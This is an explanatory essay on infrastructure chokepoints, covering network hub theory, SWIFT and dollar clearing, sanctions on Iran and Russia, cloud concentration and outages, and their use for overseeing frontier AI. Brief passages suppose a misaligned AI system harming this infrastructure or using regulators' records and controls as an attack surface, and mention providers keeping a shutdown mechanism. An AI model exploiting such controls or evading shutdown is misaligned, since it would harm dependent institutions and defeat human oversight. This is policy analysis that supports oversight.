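# Infrastructure chokepoints as weak points and as means of oversight for advanced AI

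## Network hubs and the power they give

An infrastructure chokepoint is an organisation or facility that many others rely on and cannot quickly replace, so whoever controls it can cut them off. For example, banks in most countries send payment instructions through a single messaging cooperative, a few companies rent out much of the world's cloud computing, and the most advanced computer chips come from very few factories. When a chokepoint fails, the damage reaches people who had never heard of it. Governments also use several of them to monitor what passes through and to shut out those they want to punish.

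Artificial intelligence makes this old subject more important. The developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) need chips, data centres and money, and much of this reaches them through the same few organisations. A government that wants to monitor, limit or stop their work can do so in part through those organisations. But a misaligned AI system (one that pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers and operators did not intend) could also harm the same infrastructure. Both concerns start from the general question of why networks have centres and what the people who control a centre can do with it.

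### Nodes, links and a star

Network theorists represent a system as nodes, such as banks, ports or computers, and links between them, such as accounts, shipping routes or cables. A node's degree is the number of links it has. Its betweenness is, roughly, the number of pairs of other nodes whose shortest route to each other runs through it. Nodes with a higher degree often have higher betweenness, but a node with few links can also have high betweenness. For example, the only bridge between two halves of a country has just two links, but every journey between the halves crosses it. A hub is an organisation or facility through which a large share of a network's traffic, goods or services passes.

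The simplest case is a star, with one hub linked to 100 spokes and no other links. The spokes form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, each connected only through the hub. The hub therefore has a degree of 100 and a betweenness of 4,950, while each spoke has a degree of 1 and a betweenness of zero. Losing one spoke disconnects the 99 pairs it belonged to, or 2% of the total, while losing the hub disconnects all 4,950.

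If one of the 101 nodes fails, and each is equally likely to fail, the expected loss is about 147 pairs, or 3%. A third of that expected loss comes from the 1-in-101 chance that the failed node is the hub. Any other failure loses only 2% of pairs, so an operator who judged the network by these ordinary breakdowns might well conclude that it was sturdy.

If every spoke also links to a second hub, either hub can fail without disconnecting any pair of spokes. Each hub still has 100 links, but neither is a chokepoint, because users already have a substitute. Identifying a chokepoint therefore requires knowing what users could switch to and how fast, not just how many links each hub has.

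### How hubs form

Most hubs grew without anyone planning them. In 1999 the physicists Barabási and Albert, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, proposed a very spare account of how this happens. A network starts with a few nodes and gains one more at each step. The newcomer makes a fixed number of links, m, and it links to an existing node i with probability

k_i / (k_1 + k_2 + … + k_n),

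where k_i is the degree of node i and the denominator is the sum of all degrees. A node with ten links is thus ten times as likely to gain the next one as a node with a single link.

Early leads grow under this rule. A node that joined at step t_i has on average m × √(t / t_i) links by step t, so a node that joined at step 5 has about 4.4 times as many links as one that joined at step 95, however long the network grows. Barabási and Albert call this a "rich-gets-richer" phenomenon. In the long run, the share of nodes with k links falls off as 1/k³, so nodes with twice as many links are an eighth as common. Networks with this kind of tail, called a power law, are known as "scale-free". They contain a few enormous hubs, which almost never occur in networks wired evenly at random.

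Growth and preference are both necessary for large hubs to form. When Barabási and Albert kept the growth but had new nodes link at random, the large hubs disappeared. When they kept the preference for well-connected nodes but added no new ones, links accumulated until every node was connected to every other.

However, the rule does not produce a perfect star. The hub in the star above has 100 of the 200 link-ends, so a newcomer making one link would choose it only half the time. The star persists only if preference rises faster than degree. If newcomers weighed each node by the square of its degree, they would choose the hub 99% of the time (10,000 out of 10,100). *Engineering Emergence* (2025), a study of how large-scale structure arises in networks, varies this exponent and finds the same tendency. Above 1, the networks stop being scale-free and form clusters, and eventually something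 like a star.

Barabási and Albert drew their data from film casts, web pages, scientific citations and a power grid. Firms have their own reasons to behave similarly. One is the network effect, which the political scientists Keohane and Nye (2000), in *Globalization*, describe as a product becoming more valuable once many people use it. Shared standards work like this, since a bank gains nothing from a message format that no other bank can read. Scale economies also draw customers to large providers, which can charge less because they spread their fixed costs over more customers. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, add a learning effect, in which central firms see more information and have more relationships, giving others a reason to link to them.

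In all these cases a provider's chance of winning the next user rises with the number it already has. The relation need not be exactly proportional, and its strength varies by industry. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, the introduction to a 2021 volume on the subject, Drezner notes that social media have stronger network effects than search engines. Once a hub has formed, it is also hard to dislodge. Farrell and Newman give the example of Facebook. Even with a better product, a challenger would have to persuade a great many people to move at the same time, because nobody wants to go first.

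### Random failure and targeted removal

Judging by the star, a network with hubs should survive most accidents but be very fragile at a few points. Albert, Jeong and Barabási tested this on less extreme networks in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000). They generated two networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. One had its links spread evenly at random, and the other grew by the preferential rule. They then removed nodes, either at random or in order from the most connected, and measured the size of the largest connected cluster and the average shortest path between the remaining nodes.

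In the evenly wired network, the order of removal made little difference. Paths lengthened steadily, and the network broke apart once about 28% of the nodes were gone. In the scale-free network, losing a random 5% of nodes left the average path length unchanged, because most nodes have few links and a random draw mostly hits those. Losing the most connected 5% doubled the average path length, and losing the most connected 18% or so broke the network into fragments. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, Albert and colleagues found that removing a random 2.5% had no effect, while removing the most connected 2.5% more than tripled the average path length.

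These results need to be used with care, because real networks often fail to fit the model. Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, fitted power laws to 927 network data sets from biology, technology, transport and social life, and compared the fit with that of rival curves. Only 4% showed the strongest evidence of scale-free structure, and 52% showed the weakest evidence that they were prepared to count. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, replied that this standard is unrealistically pure, and that scale-free networks are not so rare if the definition allows for noise. The dispute matters less for the study of power because, as Farrell and Newman rightly say, their argument needs only a very unequal distribution of links, whatever the exact curve. But the model's numbers do not carry over to real networks. The 18% threshold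 comes from one artificial network and is of little use for judging any bank or port.

The nodes are also hard to interpret, because each node on the Internet map that Albert and colleagues used is a whole network under one administration, often a company with equipment in many places, and the links record business relationships. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* questions what disabling such a node could mean, and points out that the removal experiment ignores how the Internet's routing system detects broken connections and reacts to them. *Internet topology at the router and autonomous system level* finds that the distribution of connections per router is cut off at the high end, probably because a physical device can handle only so many connections and so much load. Degree and betweenness remain extremely unequal among the organisations that run the networks. This suggests that concentration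 is a property of companies more than of individual machines.

Rerouting also has limits. About 97% of intercontinental internet traffic travels over some 300 undersea cables, and in 2008 a ship's anchor cut two of them off Egypt and took down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia, as Farrell and Newman recount. The damage was accidental and happened to hit a place with too few other cables to carry the traffic.

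Finally, trouble can spread by routes that a map of links does not show. In the star, a small country's banking system would be a spoke, worth 2%. In July 1997 a banking and currency crisis began in Thailand. Keohane and Nye describe the panic in South Korea and Indonesia, the Russian default, the emergency rescue of an American hedge fund, and the International Monetary Fund loan to Brazil that followed. Investors had lost confidence in one emerging market and then in others that resembled it, although no hub had failed. A model that only removes nodes cannot represent this.

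### Watching and blocking

The discussion so far has treated hubs as points of failure. Farrell and Newman ask what a government can do with a hub that works, and they describe two effects. The panopticon effect is the ability to gather information about others by watching what passes through a hub. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people at the centre could observe everyone else. The chokepoint effect is the ability to cut others off by denying them use of the hub. Stuster (2021), in *The New Network Literature*, writes that, in network theory terms, Farrell and Newman are concerned with nodes of unusually high betweenness, the brokers between parties that have no direct connection.

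Authority over the hub of the star extends to all 4,950 pairs, including those in which both spokes are foreign. The ordinary leverage of a large economy is more limited, because the country can close its own market but the target may then trade with someone else. Britain held something like the hub's position before 1914, when it dominated the world's trade finance, insurance and telegraph cables, and its officials drew up extensive plans to use that position against their adversaries' economies.

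Farrell and Newman set two conditions for a state to use a hub's power. The state must have physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, alone or together with allies. It must also have domestic institutions able to act, which means laws that permit orders to the hub, an agency that can issue them, and no domestic rule or norm that forbids them. The European Union clearly meets the first condition for the main bank-messaging hub, which has its headquarters in Belgium, but the Union's divided decision-making has made it hard for Europe to use the hub without American prodding.

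That hub is SWIFT, the cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions, and it shows both effects. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury compelled SWIFT to hand over transaction data. In 2012, American and European measures together forced it to disconnect Iranian banks. Farrell and Newman find only the panopticon effect on the internet. Most of the large online companies are American, and much of the world's traffic crosses American equipment. The National Security Agency collected data from both under legal powers that grew after 2001. But the US government had committed in the 1990s to let online commerce largely regulate itself, and it had few legal tools for ordering companies to cut foreigners off.

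The contrast is useful but imperfect, because successive American administrations also believed that an open internet served their commercial and strategic interests. It is therefore hard to tell how far the United States was unable to block and how far it was unwilling. Some blocking did occur. According to Stuster, a chapter by Natasha Tusikov in the 2021 volume describes what happened to WikiLeaks, the publisher of leaked documents, under American pressure: payment companies stopped serving it, it lost its web address, and Amazon disabled its cloud storage. This required no formal power to exclude, so persuasion may be enough when a few private firms control the hubs, at least against a small target.

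### How much power is it?

Farrell and Newman wrote against an older view, best known from the work of Keohane and Nye, that dependence runs both ways and there are many hubs. In a short 2002 article in The Christian Science Monitor, *US is not the world's hub*, Nye argued that the pattern of connections differs between military, economic and environmental affairs. He also argued that a country at the centre is itself exposed, as Americans learned from the financial contagion of 1997, and that London, Frankfurt and Tokyo matter to capital flows as well as New York. He expected the centre to weaken with time, because a hub's power comes from the lack of direct links between the other participants, and cheap communication creates those links.

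The last of these claims has proved the least accurate. Nye expected American dominance of the internet to decline as users elsewhere came to outnumber those in the United States. They did, but a large share of their online activity went through a handful of American companies. The number of users was the wrong measure because betweenness depends on where the links run.

The claim about mutual exposure has held up better. In *The End of the Long American Century* (2025), Keohane and Nye repeat their argument from the 1970s that the less dependent side of a relationship has the advantage, and list what can offset it. China sells the United States about three times as much as it buys, which should make it the weaker party, but it can punish American companies that operate in China or withhold rare minerals. By then, Farrell and Newman had moved some way towards this position. Their article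 *The Weaponized World Economy* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) describes a United States that must defend itself against other powers with chokepoints of their own.

The two sides still mean different things by "many hubs". When two hubs serve the same users in the same network, as in the star with a second centre, neither is a chokepoint. Hubs in different networks, such as payments and minerals, both remain chokepoints, but their owners gain the ability to retaliate against each other. The evidence from 2025 concerns hubs in different networks, and it offers little reassurance to third parties caught between the owners.

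The 2021 volume, which Drezner edited with Farrell and Newman, contains sharper doubts about results. Drezner accepts that the phenomenon is real but says that how real "remains a matter of serious debate". He complains that commentators now call almost anything weaponised. He judges that Russia's attempts to use its gas pipelines against its neighbours had uneven success at best. Potential members tend to be wary of networks that states build, which may be why energy and transport offer so few successful cases. Farrell and Newman concede that oil is a plainer exception, because it has so many sellers that there is no single point to control. Even where a hub exists, controlling it makes coercion easier to attempt but does not make the target more likely to give in. American financial sanctions on Iran and Venezuela under the first Trump administration caused great harm but won no concessions.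 Bruce Jentleson makes a related complaint in the same volume. As Stuster summarises it, the theory measures the power a state holds but gives too little weight to whether the state gets what it wants.

This is a strong objection to using hubs to change another government's mind. It has less force against narrower aims, such as learning who is buying a certain good or keeping certain buyers from getting it, because these do not require the other side to concede anything. Most proposals for overseeing AI through infrastructure have narrower aims of this kind.

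### One hub, two uses

An oversight lever is a hub that a government uses to monitor, limit or stop an activity. The hub's operator must have records of who is using it and be able to refuse them service. These records and controls are also part of the hub's attack surface, which is the set of points where an unauthorized person can reach and harm a system. They would be useful to an intruder for the same reason they are useful to a regulator, because whoever holds them can see or stop much of what everyone else is doing.

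Farrell and Newman's two conditions apply to states that act through law. A human intruder needs only access, not jurisdiction or a legislature, and the same would be true of a misaligned AI system. But an AI model has to run on somebody's computers. If those belong to a large provider, the model is itself a spoke, and a provider that still controls the shutdown mechanism can switch it off.

Adding a second hub makes the network more resilient but can weaken oversight. If both hubs serve every spoke, the failure or capture of one no longer disconnects anyone. But a regulator with authority over only one hub can no longer block anyone and sees only the traffic that passes through that hub. To regain its former power, the regulator would need authority over both hubs, which would require an agreement with another government if the second hub is in another country.

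## Payment and bank-messaging networks

SWIFT carries payment instructions but moves no money. A payment happens only when banks change the balances in their books. A cross-border payment in dollars therefore usually depends on a second hub, the small group of banks in the United States that clear dollars (work out and exchange what other banks owe each other).

### One payment, step by step

When a Brazilian importer pays a Vietnamese manufacturer in dollars, the payment normally passes through New York, because foreign banks keep the dollars they use for payments in accounts at banks there. These are called correspondent accounts, and the New York banks that hold them are correspondents.

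The importer's bank first takes $2 million from the importer's account. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules have already required it to identify the importer, and it now checks the names on the payment against sanctions lists. It can refuse the payment at this point. If it finds no problem, it sends an instruction over SWIFT to its correspondent bank in New York, giving the payer, the payee, their banks and the amount. SWIFT does not judge individual payments, but it stores copies of the messages for a time and can disconnect a bank altogether.

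The correspondent then lowers the Brazilian bank's balance by $2 million. If the Vietnamese bank keeps its dollars at the same correspondent, the correspondent raises that bank's balance by the same amount. Otherwise it has to pay the Vietnamese bank's correspondent, either through CHIPS, a clearing system that large banks own, or through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs. CHIPS reduces the cash that banks need by offsetting payments. If Bank A owes Bank B $100 million and Bank B owes Bank A $90 million, only $10 million has to change hands. Every bank in New York that handles the payment must obey American sanctions law, which can require it to reject the payment, or to freeze the money and report it.

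Finally, the Vietnamese bank learns over SWIFT that its balance has risen, makes its own checks and pays the manufacturer.

No one in this chain sees the whole transaction. The importer's bank knows its customer well but may know only the manufacturer's name. The New York banks see payments between many pairs of foreign banks without knowing either company. Banks also have little time to investigate. According to SWIFT's *A year of shared progress* (2025), 75% of payments reach the payee's bank within 10 minutes. On average, 80% of a payment's total transit time comes after it leaves the network, partly because of regulatory reporting and currency controls in the receiving country. Most screening before that point has to be automatic, so it works best against names already on a list.

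### Concentration in dollar clearing

SWIFT's *Global Currency Tracker* (2026) reports that more than 11,500 institutions in over 200 countries and territories use the network. They sent an average of 53.3 million messages a day in 2024, and more than 68 million on the busiest day of 2025. In May 2026 the dollar accounted for 51% of the value of payments on the network, or 59% excluding payments within the eurozone, and for 83% of trade finance. The Chinese yuan accounted for under 3% of payments and 7% of trade finance. SWIFT cautions that these figures are not complete market statistics, because banks have other ways to exchange payment information.

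Dollar clearing is far more concentrated. The Clearing House's *CHIPS Network Volume and Value Statistics* (2026), published by the company that operates CHIPS, lists 42 participants, or about one for every 270 institutions on SWIFT. In 2025 they exchanged an average of $2.01 trillion a day in about 632,000 payments. The Clearing House (2025) also reported a one-day record of $2.97 trillion. Since 2011, the number of participants has fallen by a fifth, from 52, while the number of daily payments has risen by two thirds. According to FF News, 95% of CHIPS payments are the dollar side of a transfer that begins or ends in another country.

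CHIPS and Fedwire can partly stand in for each other, so dollar payments are less fragile than they appear from these numbers. But US law covers both, so the US government keeps its control.

SWIFT is also easier to replace than correspondent banks. Banks that lose access to SWIFT can still send instructions by slower and clumsier means, but without correspondents they have nowhere to settle large dollar payments.

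### How law made SWIFT useful to governments

Farrell and Newman's account of hub power, described above, starts from the shape of the network. In *Constructing a global panopticon* (Journal of International Economic Law, 2025), Heath asks how law helped create that shape. Heath identifies four legal processes that prepare a network for use as a weapon: herding, enclosure, legibility and jurisdictional politics. The case study is SWIFT, whose history illustrates all four terms in their ordinary senses.

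Users follow one another onto a single network. In 1973, 239 banks founded SWIFT, partly because European banks feared that a large American bank would impose its own message format. In 1997, after a complaint from the French post office, the European Commission pressed SWIFT to admit every institution that met set criteria. The Commission wanted to protect competition between banks, but the change also brought more users to SWIFT.

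Payment and bank-messaging networks are closed, so their traffic passes through a system that somebody controls. SWIFT has membership rules, a private network and stored records, so a government that wants the messages can address its order to SWIFT.

Message standards have made payment traffic more legible to outsiders. After 2001 an international standard called on banks to include the payer's details with each transfer. Under one common arrangement, however, the New York bank handling a transfer between two foreign banks could not see their customers until SWIFT introduced a fuller message format in 2009. A richer standard, ISO 20022, became universal for cross-border payments in November 2025. Banks wanted it mainly for speed and automation, but its structured data is also easier to search.

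The United States and Europe have disputed whose law governs access to SWIFT's data. After 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the data to track terrorist finance. It could do so because SWIFT, although Belgian, kept a copy of its messages at a centre in the United States. American newspapers revealed the programme in 2006. SWIFT then opened a centre in Switzerland and stopped storing intra-European messages in the United States. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement on American access in February 2010, but a revised one took effect that August. It lets Europol, the EU's police agency, check each American request and restricts use of the data to terrorism and its financing.

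Heath's approach is a useful correction to accounts that attribute the hub's power to its position alone. The data centre, the message fields and the open membership were all chosen, mostly by people who were not thinking about coercion. The 2010 agreement is also evidence that law can limit what a government can see without closing the hub.

### Iran and Russia

US banks could clear certain dollar payments for Iranian customers, if the payments began and ended at foreign banks, until the Treasury withdrew this exemption in November 2008. In March 2012, a European Union decision required SWIFT to disconnect about 30 Iranian banks. *Weak Links in Finance and Supply Chains are Easily Weaponized* (Farrell and Newman, 2022) describes how Iranian companies struggled to get paid for oil, exports fell dramatically, and some buyers offered tea, zips and bricks instead of money. How much the disconnection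 contributed is hard to determine, because Europe also banned imports of Iranian oil that year and the US was increasing its pressure on other buyers.

Most of the banks returned to the network in 2016, after the nuclear agreement. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and the EU forbade European companies to comply with them. SWIFT nevertheless suspended several Iranian banks that November. In their original article, Farrell and Newman expected that the United States and its allies could use SWIFT to cut others off only "so long as they agree". The 2018 suspension suggests that full agreement isn't necessary. The banks that run SWIFT need access to the American financial system, so the threat of American penalties may be enough even when European law forbids compliance.

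The measures against Russia were larger, but they had deliberate gaps. In March 2022 the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks. It initially exempted Sberbank, the largest Russian bank, and Gazprombank because both handled payments for energy that Europe was still buying. Sberbank lost access in June. The United States barred Sberbank from correspondent accounts at American banks and froze the American assets of VTB, another large bank. In July 2025 the EU expanded its messaging ban into a full ban on transactions with the listed banks, which suggests that they could still do business in Europe without SWIFT.

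Some analysts had predicted that removing Russian banks could set off a crisis like the one that nearly followed the failure of Lehman Brothers in 2008. Farrell and Newman note that those early predictions were wrong, but also describe a case in which the United States had to back down. In 2018 it imposed sanctions on the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska and his companies. One of them, Rusal, supplied so much aluminium that the sanctions threatened European carmakers, and the United States in effect wound down some of the sanctions once Deripaska's ownership stake fell.

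### Theft and breakdown

In February 2016, thieves sent 35 orders over SWIFT in the name of Bangladesh's central bank, asking the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay $951 million from the central bank's account there. The New York Fed carried out five of them, worth $101 million. Bangladesh got back the $20 million sent to Sri Lanka, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, and by the end of the year Bangladesh had recovered only about $15 million of that. The governor of Bangladesh's central bank resigned, and the Philippine authorities fined the bank that had received the money. American prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer.

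SWIFT's central systems kept working throughout. The weakness was at a member's end of the network, and the orders looked to the receiving bank like any others from a customer it knew. SWIFT responded with a security programme that "requires mandatory controls and audits at each endpoint", as its executive Marianne Demarchi told a conference (Eurofi, 2025). The programme makes SWIFT a regulator of its own members, which number more than 11,500 institutions.

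In November 2023, ransomware disabled systems at the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China's American brokerage arm, which settles trades in US government bonds for other firms. Reuters reported that the unit temporarily owed $9 billion to BNY Mellon, the bank that settled its trades, and that its Chinese parent had to supply it with capital. The bond market coped, but the firm was one of many that offered this service and had a very rich owner, so the episode is weak evidence about what would happen if a more central firm failed.

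### Banks and cyber-capable models

On 7 April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws, and limited access to selected partners. The same day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Wall Street banks to make sure the banks were taking precautions.

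ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (July 2026), from the EU board that monitors risks to the whole financial system, reports that banks may now have hours to repair a known flaw before attackers can exploit it widely, instead of the weeks they once had. Banks also have to test each repair, because a hasty one could itself interrupt payments. The ESRB concludes that no fully effective framework for reducing the risk yet exists, and expects attackers to have the advantage in the short to medium term.

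*A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, argues that when many banks use the same software or supplier, each has too little reason to look for flaws, because the bank that finds and reports one bears the cost while all of them benefit. It recommends coordinated scanning and information sharing. In August, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, wrote to G20 finance ministers that frontier AI could change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk". He called for safer model releases and more resilient third-party providers (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

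These warnings rest more on tests of what models can do than on recorded losses at payment systems. Aldasoro and colleagues found that publications of critical software flaws rose from 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 after 1 April 2026, but caution that the count also reflects the growth of the software industry and of security research. Defenders can use the same models. *When machines attack* (2026), a Financial Stability Institute paper, points to faster detection of both flaws and threats. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more will depend partly on whether banks, which have a lot of old software, can patch flaws as fast as the models find them.

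It is less clear what bank supervisors can contribute. They usually ask banks to hold more capital against a risk, but capital does not restart a payment system that has stopped. According to UK Finance, the Bank of England is considering tests of disruption at many firms at once. In December, Martin Moloney, a senior Financial Stability Board official, said it was "not obvious or clear" how regulators would develop the tools they need (The Jerusalem Post, *Global finance watchdogs struggle to mitigate growing cyber risks, official warn*). He added that governments treat the matter as national security and may disagree about what to do, which makes it awkward for an international body to set a standard.

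### A shared standard as a single weakness

In the same week, on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Reliance on this cryptography is an example of dependence that a map of payment links would not show. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

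Neither the companies nor the US government described an emergency. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that three American agencies had said on 2 December that the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods based on different mathematics. The findings do not affect the US standards for these methods. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch by several years, to the first half of 2027.

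Banks are on slower timetables. Britain's national schedule sets a deadline of 2031 for the highest-priority services and 2035 for everyone else. Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026) reported on 2 December that financial regulators wanted contingency plans but had left the deadlines unchanged. Two days later, The News International's *Bank of England urges lenders to upgrade quantum security without delay* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the Bank had told lenders at a meeting to move faster. The Swiss regulator had found institutions with no action plan.

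Unlike a hub, a cryptographic standard carries no traffic, and nobody can disconnect a bank from it. But thousands of institutions use the same few methods because, as with SWIFT's message formats, both ends of a connection must use the same one. A flaw in a method can therefore affect all the institutions that use it at once, and a second payment system offers no protection if it relies on the same mathematics. A bank also cannot replace a method alone if its counterparties are unable to follow. *Is the U.S. Banking System Ready for a Post-Quantum Future?* (Meghji, 2026) argues that SWIFT and foreign supervisors, more than Washington, set the hardest deadline for American banks. SWIFT can help with the change because it can require thousands of members to move together. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) sensibly concludes that readiness means being able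 to change algorithms quickly, whichever one is in use.

### What financial oversight could do about AI

Banks already identify customers, screen names, and report suspicious payments. Governments could use this work to oversee AI in at least three ways, and parts of each already exist.

Investigators can trace payments for smuggled chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas by a Texas company and its owner in a case involving at least $160 million of advanced Nvidia chips. Its investigators found that more than $50 million in wire transfers had come from China. Since 2022, the US Treasury and Commerce Departments have also asked banks to flag payments that may involve evasion of export controls, the rules that require a licence to send certain goods abroad. But no system reliably identifies chip purchases as they happen. A payment message names the parties but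 often contains little about the goods, and a bank usually sees shipping papers only if it finances the trade. SWIFT's records would give a wider view, but the 2010 agreement with the EU limits American use of the European data to terrorism. Searching the data for chip buyers would require new terms.

The United States also sanctions buyers, with measures that vary widely in strength. The Commerce Department's Entity List, which includes several Chinese AI companies, restricts what suppliers may send to a listed company but does not freeze its money. The Treasury's blocking sanctions freeze a target's assets and cut it off from dollar clearing. In December 2023 the United States went further against Russia, threatening to deny correspondent accounts to foreign banks that served its military industry. Banks in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates then became much more cautious with Russian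 customers. A similar threat against banks that process payments for smuggled AI chips would be a new use of an existing power. Using this power to enforce an international limit on AI training is a more distant proposal, since no such limit exists.

One financial rule already refers to AI training. Since January 2025 the US Treasury has barred Americans from certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That figure is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. The rule limits a developer's access to American capital, but a company that has other investors and already owns its chips can keep developing models.

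The last use concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user and may make payments along the way. Any bank account an agent uses legally belongs to a person or company, and KYC rules already require the bank to identify that customer. The rules do not require the bank to know whether a person or software made a payment, or whose model the software runs on. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring. Visa and Mastercard introduced schemes in 2025 that help merchants recognise agents, but these are commercial and voluntary. A general duty to link every paying agent to a responsible person remains a proposal. It would also have to deal with cryptocurrency wallets, which software can control without a bank account.

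## Cloud providers as points of failure and points of inspection

A cloud provider knows much more about what a customer's payment buys than the bank that passes the payment on, because the provider owns the machines and customers can reach them only through systems it runs.

Suppose a hospital group rents servers for its appointment system. It opens an account and provides payment details. The provider's identity service checks whether each request from the group's staff or software is authorized. If the group requests ten servers, the provider's control software allocates space for them on physical machines, connects the servers to a network and starts recording usage for the monthly bill. The group installs its own programs and decides what they do, but the provider can lock the account, cut the connection or stop the servers, and the group cannot physically prevent it.

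Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, estimated that in the last quarter of 2025 Amazon took 28% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%. These shares understate dependence on the three companies, because many smaller companies that sell software to hospitals, banks and airlines rent servers from them.

*Critical Infrastructure and the Cloud*, published in 2023 by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, names two consequences of relying on cloud providers. The first is compounded dependence, in which many organisations, often in seemingly unrelated sectors, rely on the same few providers and on the same components inside them. The second is delegated control, in which customers leave decisions about design and security to the provider and lose much of their ability to see how the system works. A hospital group could test its own programs thoroughly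 and never learn that its database, logins and backups all rely on a single component.

### Ten firms and one provider

If ten firms run their own computers and each has an independent 1% chance of an outage on any given day, the chance that all ten fail that day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which in practice means never. If all ten instead rent from one provider that fails on 1% of days, and its outages take all ten offline, the chance rises to 1%, or three to four days a year.

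If ten firms are each down on 1% of days, an average of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 firms are down per day, whether they fail independently or all depend on one cloud provider. With independent firms, at least one is down on 9.6% of days (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and it is nearly always just one. With a shared provider, none are down on 99% of days, and all ten are down on the other 1%. Each firm's own record would look the same before and after moving to the shared provider, but customers would notice a difference. If the ten firms are the pharmacies in a town, people can walk to another when one closes, but not when all ten do.

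Large providers may well be more reliable than the computer rooms they replace. If the shared provider fails on only 0.1% of days, each firm has a tenth of the outages it had before. But all the firms failing on the same day is 10¹⁷ times as likely as it was when their failures were independent.

How much a second provider helps depends on how firms use it. If five firms rent from each of two independent providers, and each provider fails on 1% of days, all ten firms are down on 0.01% of days, but the average number down per day is still 0.1, the same as with a single provider. If every firm instead keeps a working copy with both providers and can switch at once, the average also falls, to 0.001. That arrangement is expensive, and each firm weighs the cost only against its own outages, so it has little reason to pay to make its failures less likely to coincide with those of other firms.

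### Two outages in 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, a fault occurred in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia. According to Amazon's account, two copies of an automatic program were updating the address records for DynamoDB, a database service. One was running late and overwrote a newer set of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old set as out of date, which left DynamoDB with no address. The automation could not repair this, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

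The database was working again in under three hours, but the whole event lasted more than 14. The system that assigns new servers depended on the database and had built up a backlog it could not clear, and network faults followed. Servers that were already running stayed healthy. Meanwhile, in a clear example of delegated control, a system holding account data wrongly blocked legitimate customers from opening support cases.

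Ookla, whose Downdetector site collects user complaints, recorded more than 17 million reports about some 3,500 companies. Those affected included banks, games, messaging apps and the British tax authority, which had little in common except that they relied on Amazon. Amazon's own account does not give the number of people affected.

According to Google's incident report, the outage of 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, the component that checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. A policy update with blank fields spread around the world within seconds, and new code that could not handle the blanks crashed wherever it read them. Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes, but full recovery took more than seven hours.

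Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, had stored part of the data for one of its main services with Google. So several Cloudflare products failed for almost two and a half hours, including for customers who had never bought anything from Google. The failure is an example of what the Atlantic Council calls compounded dependence.

The calculation above shows the correct direction of the effect but only a crude estimate of its size. Neither outage stopped every customer. Amazon's was centred on one of its many regions, and companies with servers already running, or with working copies elsewhere, often carried on. A 1% daily chance of a whole provider failing is also far too high. But both faults spread past the boundaries that customers might have expected to contain them. Google's update reached all regions almost at once through the component that checks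 requests, which shows that inspection equipment in the path of all traffic can become a single point of failure.

### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes using cloud providers as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Providers would identify their customers, keep records of large-scale use, report some of it and suspend customers who broke the rules. Most already do much of this for billing and security. The proposal would also require them to do it for a government, which amounts to a know-your-customer rule for compute.

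A provider can often recognise a very large training run from its own invoices. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, and a well-run job might sustain 40% of that. A customer who uses 30,000 of them for 100 days therefore has enough for

30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 10²⁶ operations.

The provider can also observe network traffic and electricity use. Training on thousands of chips tends to produce heavy, steady traffic between them, while traffic for a model that serves the public rises and falls with its users' daily routines.

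These signals don't show what the model is for. Without opening the customer's files, a provider cannot tell what data went into training or whether the result is dangerous. Some scientific simulations can also resemble training. Training has become harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because developers now train models partly by having them generate many attempts at a task. Encryption that protects data during processing further limits what a provider can see, and each provider sees only the part of a customer's computing that it hosts. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so it is both provider and developer, and a customer check would achieve nothing.

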